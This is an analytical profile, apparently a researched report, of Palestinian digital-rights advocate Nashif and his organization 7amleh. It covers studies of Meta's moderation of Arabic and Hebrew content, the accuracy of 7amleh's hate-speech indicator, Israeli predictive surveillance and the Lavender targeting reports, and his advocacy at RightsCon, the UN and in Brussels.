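The most detailed study is by Magdy and colleagues. On May 23, 2021, just after that month's war in Gaza, they asked Arab Facebook users to submit posts the company had deleted. They received 588 responses in two weeks and kept the 448 that included the full text. About 82 percent of these posts concerned the conflict, and 41 percent were about Palestinian armed groups and their leaders. To check that the posts were genuine, the researchers posted ten of them from a new account, which Facebook banned the next day.

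They then hired 106 Arab annotators through a crowdsourcing company. Ten annotators judged each post against an Arabic translation of Facebook's rules, without knowing that the post came from Facebook or had been removed. The researchers mixed in fifty posts with obvious answers and dropped any annotator who got more than a fifth of them wrong.

Of the 4,480 judgments, 59.4 percent found no violation. At least seven of the ten annotators found no violation in 53 percent of the posts, and at least seven found a violation in 33 percent. The annotators were split on the rest. When asked for their personal opinion, they wanted to keep more posts, opposing removal in 71.2 percent of judgments. They readily condemned hate speech, including hatred of Jews, but not support for Palestinian armed groups.

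That last result makes the study hard to interpret. One deleted post was a prayer for Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. The annotators considered it ordinary decency toward the dead, while Facebook may have considered it praise for a terrorist leader, which its rules forbid. The disagreement is partly about what the rule means, so the 59.4 percent is not an error rate. The sample was also far from random. Only 4 percent of the contributors were in Palestine, and 93 percent already considered Facebook highly biased. All the annotators were Arab, and the study had no deleted Hebrew posts for comparison. The paper includes no response from Meta.

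Meta itself commissioned the second inquiry. Its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, had recommended an outside investigation in September 2021, according to the Free Speech Project's *Report finds Facebook censored Free Speech rights of Palestinian users*. The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) published its review a year later. It found that Meta over-enforced its rules in Arabic, removing posts that didn't break them, and under-enforced them in Hebrew, leaving up posts that did. One reason was that Meta had a working classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. BSR made 21 recommendations. Magdy and colleagues reported that Meta promised to carry out ten and parts of four more. Meta also promised to study whether others were feasible.

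Human Rights Watch published the third, *Meta's Broken Promises*, in December 2023. It asked users for examples and examined 1,050 cases of removal or other suppression on Facebook and Instagram from that October and November. All but one involved peaceful support for Palestinians. Meta admitted mistakes but denied deliberately suppressing any side, and said that about a thousand examples out of everything posted on the war could not prove systemic censorship. The same limit applies to the cases 7amleh collects, but Human Rights Watch's examples resembled the errors BSR had found.

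BSR's review deserves the most weight, because BSR had access to Meta's own data and looked at both languages. It supports Nashif on the unequal results but not on the motive, since it found the bias unintentional. In 2017 he and Fatafta had suggested that Facebook cooperated with Israel because it wanted to protect a profitable market, feared lawsuits, and had a Tel Aviv office close to Israeli politicians. Those are reasonable guesses about why a company might grant government requests, but they aren't needed to explain why Facebook had no Hebrew classifier.

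### What has Meta changed?

Meta began building a Hebrew classifier in 2022. According to internal documents cited in *Racism and Incitement Index 2024* (Salahat and Qadi, 2025), it was still not working well in October 2023. In July 2024 Meta said it had stopped removing posts simply for containing the Arabic word *shaheed* ("martyr"), though it can still remove them if they break its rules in another way. This change partly addressed Nashif's complaint about keywords.

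In early 2025, Meta made a larger change and focused its automatic filters on the most serious violations. It switched off some systems that made too many mistakes and required more confidence before others could remove a post. Meta said this halved its mistakes in the United States within months, but that figure did not show whether mistakes on Arabic posts fell. Salahat and Qadi, writing for 7amleh, feared that more violent Hebrew posts would stay up. The change could reduce the wrongful removal of Arabic posts that BSR found, while worsening the failure it found to remove violating Hebrew posts.

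7amleh's *Quarterly Report* (2026) covers 908 documented cases from January to March. Incitement and hate speech made up 86 percent of them, and removals and account restrictions made up about 8 percent. Israel was still sending Meta takedown requests that spring.

### The hate speech indicator

Nashif has long argued that Israel pursues Palestinians over their posts while ignoring hatred in Hebrew. "It is very one-sided," he told TRT World, referring to Israeli law enforcement online. To measure that hatred, 7amleh launched an automated tool, the Violence Indicator, in autumn 2023.

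Salahat and Qadi described the system in 2024. It collected posts containing hateful or violent keywords and hashtags from X, and posts and comments from hundreds of chosen pages on Facebook. 7amleh's own classifiers then determined whether each text was hate speech and what kind of motive it had, such as political or racial. Large language models sorted the texts into finer categories. 7amleh reported that the system was 84 percent accurate.

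Nashif had earlier co-written a paper on the same problem, *Offensive Hebrew Corpus and Detection using BERT*, with Hamad, Jarrar and others. They used 55 keywords to collect 15,881 tweets, which three Palestinian students from Haifa labeled by hand. Their best model scored 68 percent on their own test data. They do not say that it became the indicator, but the paper shows how difficult the labeling is. The students marked as hate a tweet telling Ahmad Tibi, an Arab member of the Knesset, that he was an Arab nationalist who wanted to destroy Israel as a Jewish state. Others would call that a harsh political accusation, and Nashif makes much the same complaint about Israel's use of the word "incitement".

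On an undated fundraising page, 7amleh said the indicator had found more than 2.5 million pieces of harmful content since the war began. How many of those were really hateful depends on the tool's accuracy and on how common hatred is in the posts it collects. If the tool is right 84 percent of the time about hateful and harmless posts alike, and half the posts it collects are hateful, then 84 percent of those it flags are hateful, or about 2.1 million of the 2.5 million. But only 7.6 percent of the tweets in the paper were offensive, even though the researchers had searched for likely keywords. In 1,000 tweets like those, a tool with the same accuracy would correctly flag about 64 and wrongly flag about 148. Only 30 percent of the flagged posts would then be hateful, or about 750,000 of the 2.5 million. Wartime posts probably contain more hatred than the paper's tweets, which date from the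 winter of 2020–21, so the true number may well be higher.

Even the low estimate is a great deal of hatred, but a count of this kind cannot show what share of Hebrew posts are hateful, because the tool is used to search for hateful posts. 7amleh (2023) reported that it had flagged 103,000 of 120,000 posts, or 86 percent, collected in the first days of the war. If it chose those posts by keyword, that percentage doesn't apply to Hebrew posts in general. The count also doesn't show that a platform reviewed each post and decided to leave it up, and it isn't a fair way to compare platforms. In 2024, 79 percent of the hits came from X, which Salahat and Qadi took as proof that X didn't moderate violent Hebrew content at all, but 7amleh had collected posts from X and Facebook in different ways.

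The indicator's totals are also unreliable for comparing years. It counted more than 10 million items for 2023, according to 7amleh's *Racism and Incitement Index* (2024), and 12,482,041 for 2024. 7amleh's *Hashtag Palestine 2025* (2026) reported 125,947 for 2025, about 1 percent of the previous year's total, without explaining the drop. The decline more likely came from 7amleh collecting far fewer posts than from a 99 percent fall in hatred during a war. X had restricted access to its data, and rising costs had already forced cuts in late 2024.

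7amleh has applied the same method to Palestinian society. In July 2024 it launched an Arabic version, which found about 261,000 violent items since January (7amleh, 2024). Nearly half were based on gender.

### Predicting suspects

In the 2017 brief, Nashif and Fatafta argued that Israel used social media to decide whom to arrest. A wave of attacks, mostly by teenagers who belonged to no armed group, had begun in October 2015. Israeli intelligence could not find the attackers by watching known organizations, so it turned to Facebook. Citing the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, Nashif and Fatafta described a program that monitored tens of thousands of young Palestinians' accounts. It looked for words such as *shaheed* and "Al Aqsa" and for photos of Palestinians whom Israel had recently killed or jailed, and compared the results with its profile of a likely attacker. Nashif wrote in 2019 that such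 systems also used age, gender and location.

According to the brief, Israel arrested about 800 Palestinians over their posts, usually for incitement. Posts with more likes and shares were more likely to lead to charges and a longer sentence.

Nashif and Fatafta objected that the system picked out suspects by predicting violence, when there had been no attack or even a plan for one. False alarms are a problem here, as they are in 7amleh's indicator, but the consequences are much worse. Very few of the young people being watched would ever attack anyone, so even an accurate program would flag mostly harmless people. The brief is less convincing when it attributes all 800 or so arrests to the algorithm. It does not show how many began with a computer's warning rather than with an informer or an officer reading Facebook.

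It also criticized the Palestinian Authority, whose new cybercrime law made internet providers keep users' data for at least three years and allowed up to a year in prison for publishing news that endangered "public order". But the two authors saw a difference in scale. In their view, Israel's technology made every Palestinian a suspect, while the Authority used public posts to go after its critics.

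### AI in war

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to choose people to kill in Gaza. According to Fortune (2024), the publications' intelligence sources said Lavender was trained on data such as photos and phone records. Democracy Now! reported that it had listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians, with little human oversight. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence. Human Rights Watch (2024) considered Lavender's ratings of people risky.

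Nashif's Al-Shabaka and New Arab articles all predate these reports, and none discusses AI targeting or technology companies' contracts with the military. The closest is a passage in the 2017 brief on Israel's surveillance industry. He and Fatafta pointed out that veterans of Unit 8200, an elite army intelligence unit, had founded companies such as NSO Group, and argued that they took their expertise from the military into the private sector, with no legal barrier between the two.

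*Hashtag Palestine 2025*, 7amleh's annual report, criticized technology companies for supplying cloud services and AI to Israeli military and intelligence bodies, and warned that Gaza could become a "testing ground" for AI-assisted warfare. Nashif, who runs 7amleh, presumably agrees with the report, but these are the organization's words rather than his.

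## What part has he played in international forums?

Nashif's best-documented appearance abroad was at RightsCon in Taipei in February 2025. Access Now, an international digital rights group, hosts this summit on human rights and technology. It usually draws civil society organizations, policymakers, companies and researchers, according to CADE's *RightsCon 2026 cancelled* (2026). For the 2026 meeting, the organizers had prepared more than 500 sessions and expected over 2,600 people in person and 1,100 online, according to Access Now's *A statement to our community* (2026).

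In its programme for Taipei, 7amleh (2025) announced two roles for Nashif, both on February 26. In the morning he was to moderate "Tech Giants and Genocide", a one-hour panel on how large platforms enable genocide and stoke violence against indigenous communities. The speakers were to be Timnit Gebru, a well-known critic of the AI industry who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute; Htaike Htaike Aung of the Myanmar Internet Project; Haiyuer Kuerban of the World Uyghur Congress; and Jalal Abukhater, 7amleh's advocacy manager. In the afternoon Nashif and Abukhater were to present a new campaign, #ReconnectGaza. 7amleh's *From Digital Justice to Connectivity* (2025) later confirmed that both events took place, but the evidence for Nashif's part in them is the programme, published two weeks earlier.

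The panel put Palestinian complaints about platforms beside those of Uyghurs and people from Myanmar. This helps 7amleh find allies, but it also complicates Nashif's explanation of how platforms behave. In 2017, he and Marwa Fatafta suggested that Facebook cooperated with the Israeli government because of its business interests in Israel. If platforms have also failed people in Myanmar, where Israel is not involved, neglect of users outside the richest markets may explain a good part of the problem.

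7amleh announced no speaker from a technology company for either event, although companies do attend RightsCon. Nashif's colleagues also had their own sessions. Taysir Mathlouthi, 7amleh's EU advocacy officer, spoke about internet shutdowns in Gaza and, in French, about the censorship of pro-Palestinian voices in France. Two others were to help run a workshop on the use of generative AI to abuse women and LGBTQ people in the Arab region.

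### #ReconnectGaza

The campaign launch was in a hotel across the road from the conference venue, and people could also watch online. Mathlouthi wrote for APC that about 70 people took part. In *Launching #ReconnectGaza* (2025), 7amleh said the war had damaged 75 percent of Gaza's telecommunications infrastructure and completely destroyed 50 percent, but gave no source for these estimates.

Gaza's networks were poor even before the war. Its mobile service is limited to 2G, which carries calls and text messages but is too slow for online classes or video appointments with a doctor. 7amleh blames Israel, which has refused Palestinian companies the radio spectrum and equipment for anything faster. Israel cites security, and often classes telecommunications equipment as "dual-use", meaning armed groups could use it too.

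The campaign first asked for emergency measures: satellite internet, mobile phone masts on trailers, and eSIMs, which are SIM cards that people can download. It then asked for long-term investment in fiber-optic cables and networks that run on renewable energy. It also called for protection for the workers who repair the lines, and accountability for attacks on them. Its most political demand was for a Palestinian telecommunications sector free from Israeli control. 7amleh's *Reconnecting Gaza, Empowering the Future* linked these demands to Palestinians' right to stay in Gaza, after President Trump had suggested removing them all.

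These demands went to governments, international bodies and technology companies, but the petition was addressed to the member states of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology. The ITU had already passed a resolution to support rebuilding the Palestinian telecommunications sector in June 2024, eight months before the campaign's launch. 7amleh described progress since the resolution as slow.

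The ITU can offer technical help, find money and coordinate donors, but equipment still can't enter Gaza unless Israel allows it. 7amleh has acknowledged that rebuilding also "hinges on a sustained cessation of hostilities". The Internet Society, a nonprofit that works to extend and protect the internet, considered satellite equipment hard to import under the blockade and thought Israeli control probably made Palestinian autonomy over the networks unachievable. It preferred a national emergency telecommunications plan, along lines the ITU recommends. One of its staff, Hanna Kreitem, was on the announced panel for the launch in Taipei, so 7amleh was talking to people who knew the obstacles.

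eSIMs avoid the import problem because nobody has to ship anything, and donated ones have kept some people in Gaza connected, according to 7amleh. Those donations were already under way when 7amleh wrote its appeal for support, so they aren't a result of it either.

The campaign has gained supporters. EFF, the American digital rights group, joined in March 2025 and later condemned communications blackouts in Gaza as part of the campaign. But in December 2025 speakers at a 7amleh conference still described an urgent need to rebuild the networks, and there is no evidence that the campaign has got any equipment into Gaza.

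### RightsCon in Tunis and Lusaka

7amleh had been going to RightsCon for years when it took a delegation of Palestinian advocates to the 2019 meeting in Tunis. It organized two sessions there and joined a third, run by the free speech group Article 19. Lina Hegazi, a colleague of Nashif's, moderated the first session, on "The Palestinian Cause for Digital Freedoms", according to 7amleh (2019). RightsCon's organizers profiled 7amleh in their *Community Updates*, citing Nashif on the group's aims and reporting that it had trained more than 1,500 young people in digital security in 2018. It is unclear whether Nashif spoke in Tunis.

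The 2026 meeting never took place. It was due to open in Lusaka, Zambia's capital, on May 5, but on April 28 state media announced that the government had postponed it. The government said it needed fuller disclosure of the discussion topics. The technology minister had earlier mentioned security clearances for some speakers, according to Human Rights Watch's *Zambia Summit on Human Rights Technology Effectively Canceled* (2026), which called the official reasons "flimsy".

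Access Now blamed China. It said the technology ministry had told it by phone on April 27 that Chinese diplomats were objecting to the Taiwanese participants. Several sources then told the organizers informally that the summit could go ahead if they moderated certain topics and excluded communities at risk, including the Taiwanese, even from online sessions. Access Now refused, and the online event did not take place either. Access Now's account depends on a phone call and messages from people it did not name. But the government had publicly endorsed the summit only two days before postponing it, and the reasons it gave don't explain such a sudden change.

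Nashif's plans for Lusaka are unknown. The conditions Access Now described could easily have ruled out a panel like the one in Taipei, which included a Uyghur speaker.

### The United Nations

It isn't possible to confirm that Nashif has addressed a UN meeting. 7amleh has a presence at the UN, but the clearest examples involve one of his colleagues or a written text.

On September 26, 2024, 7amleh held a panel on technology companies and the war in Gaza at the Palais des Nations, the UN's headquarters in Geneva. The panel was called "Tech Giants and Genocide", a title 7amleh used again in Taipei. The United Nations' *NGO Action News* listed three speakers, Abukhater, Fatafta (by then at Access Now) and Fernanda Hopenhaym, who chaired the UN's Working Group on Business and Human Rights. The discussion was to cover Meta, Google, X, Microsoft and Amazon, and 7amleh's *Tech Giants and Genocide*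 (2024) added that the panel would look at legal ways to hold companies to account. 7amleh organized the event itself, so holding it in a UN building was not the same as being invited to address a UN body.

In 2021, 7amleh and APC submitted a written statement ahead of the 47th session of the Human Rights Council. They reported that 7amleh had documented more than 500 cases of censorship of Palestinian political speech that May, and over 40 examples of hate speech and incitement against Palestinians. Nashif may well have helped to write the statement, but it came from the two organizations rather than from him personally.

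### Brussels

Nashif's role is easier to see in Brussels, where 7amleh and six other organizations were setting up a "Global Majority House" in November 2024. "Global majority" is a term for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, who make up most of the world's population. The other founders included the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, a free speech research center in Argentina, and the Myanmar Internet Project, whose Htaike Htaike Aung was on Nashif's panel in Taipei three months later. They wanted to share an office, meet with officials and perhaps lodge visiting campaigners, according to *Advocates and Researchers Set Up "Global Majority House" in Brussels* (Jahangir, 2024).

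The Digital Services Act (DSA) drew them to Brussels. This EU law requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the risks their services create and report on how they handle content. Nashif said a strong presence in the city would let the groups hold companies accountable under the law and explore "potential litigation under EU laws". He added, "We don't have access to these regulatory tools in our regions."

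The DSA covers services offered to people in the EU, so it is of little direct use to someone whose post disappears in Gaza or Haifa. The founders were counting on indirect effects. A company that improves its Arabic moderation for users in Paris might do the same elsewhere, and other countries might copy the EU's definitions. The founders also saw a danger that repressive governments could use such laws to silence critics, as Tijana Cvjeticanin of the Bosnian group Zašto ne warned. Nashif, who had opposed Israel's "Facebook law" on similar grounds, wanted to make sure the tools were "not politicized".

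His title at the House, chair of the Global Majority House Coalition, comes from the speaker biography that International Media Support, a Danish organization that supports journalism, published for its 2025 conference in Copenhagen. Jahangir had described a project led jointly by its member organizations, without mentioning a chair, and Nighat Dad of the Digital Rights Foundation explained most of the plans. She also spoke for the project in Dachwitz's *How activists want to bring Global Majority perspectives into EU tech policy*. Nashif may therefore have become chair only after the House was established.

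On December 2, 2025, he opened 7amleh's second annual European conference, also in Brussels. According to 7amleh (2025), he argued that business and human rights frameworks, which set out how companies should respect human rights, were becoming less effective at holding large technology companies accountable. The UN group whose chair had joined 7amleh's panel in Geneva specializes in these frameworks. Nashif asked the participants to find new solutions together. His doubts fit with his interest in the DSA and in going to court, since a company can ignore a principle more easily than it can ignore a regulator. Mathlouthi and Abukhater moderated the panels that followed.

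### Advisory posts and media projects

The Copenhagen biography listed Nashif on the advisory board of the Digital Democracy Initiative, a Danish government programme that supports civil society groups working for democracy online, and in the Global Reference Group of DW Akademie, Deutsche Welle's training academy. The reference group's name suggests that it is consultative. Neither post is likely to have given him control over policy or grants, but both gave him regular contact with institutions that fund work like 7amleh's.

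DW Akademie was helping to fund 7amleh by 2019. Without a date for Nashif's appointment, it is unclear whether the advisory role helped to bring in funding or resulted from it.

The same biography lists him as the founder and publisher of Sabra, which it calls an independent Palestinian media platform. It is unclear which of these posts, including the chair in Brussels, he still held in 2026.

Before that, he had co-founded two smaller ventures: Untold Palestine, an online project that tells stories about Palestinian life, and, according to Al-Shabaka, Wusol Digital Academy, which teaches digital marketing. Both were similar to 7amleh's early work.

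### Allies, officials and policy

The same people and organizations appear repeatedly in Nashif's work, and these connections are probably the most useful thing an organizer like him gets from conferences. Fatafta wrote with him in 2017, spoke for 7amleh's cause in Geneva and was on the announced panel for the #ReconnectGaza launch. ARIJ, a network of Arab investigative journalists, listed him as a speaker at its 2022 forum, and its director general, Rawan Damen, was on the speaker list for 7amleh's own forum in 2025.

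That forum also brought 7amleh closer to people with some power over Gaza's networks than the Taipei launch had. Besides Nashif, 7amleh listed the Palestinian telecommunications minister, Abdelrazzak Natsheh, and the chief technology officer of the mobile phone company Ooredoo Palestine. Irene Khan, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, spoke about the destruction of the networks and said that governments and technology companies had a duty to uphold digital rights, according to 7amleh's *Palestine Digital Activism Forum 2025 Highlights Disrupted Connectivity* (2025).

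Khan had her own mandate to speak about free expression, and the member of the European Parliament who addressed the Brussels conference praised the Palestinian solidarity movement. Both were already sympathetic, so their attendance doesn't show that 7amleh changed anyone's mind. A decision by a government, a company or an EU regulator that drew on something Nashif had presented at one of these meetings would be better evidence of influence, but none has come to light.
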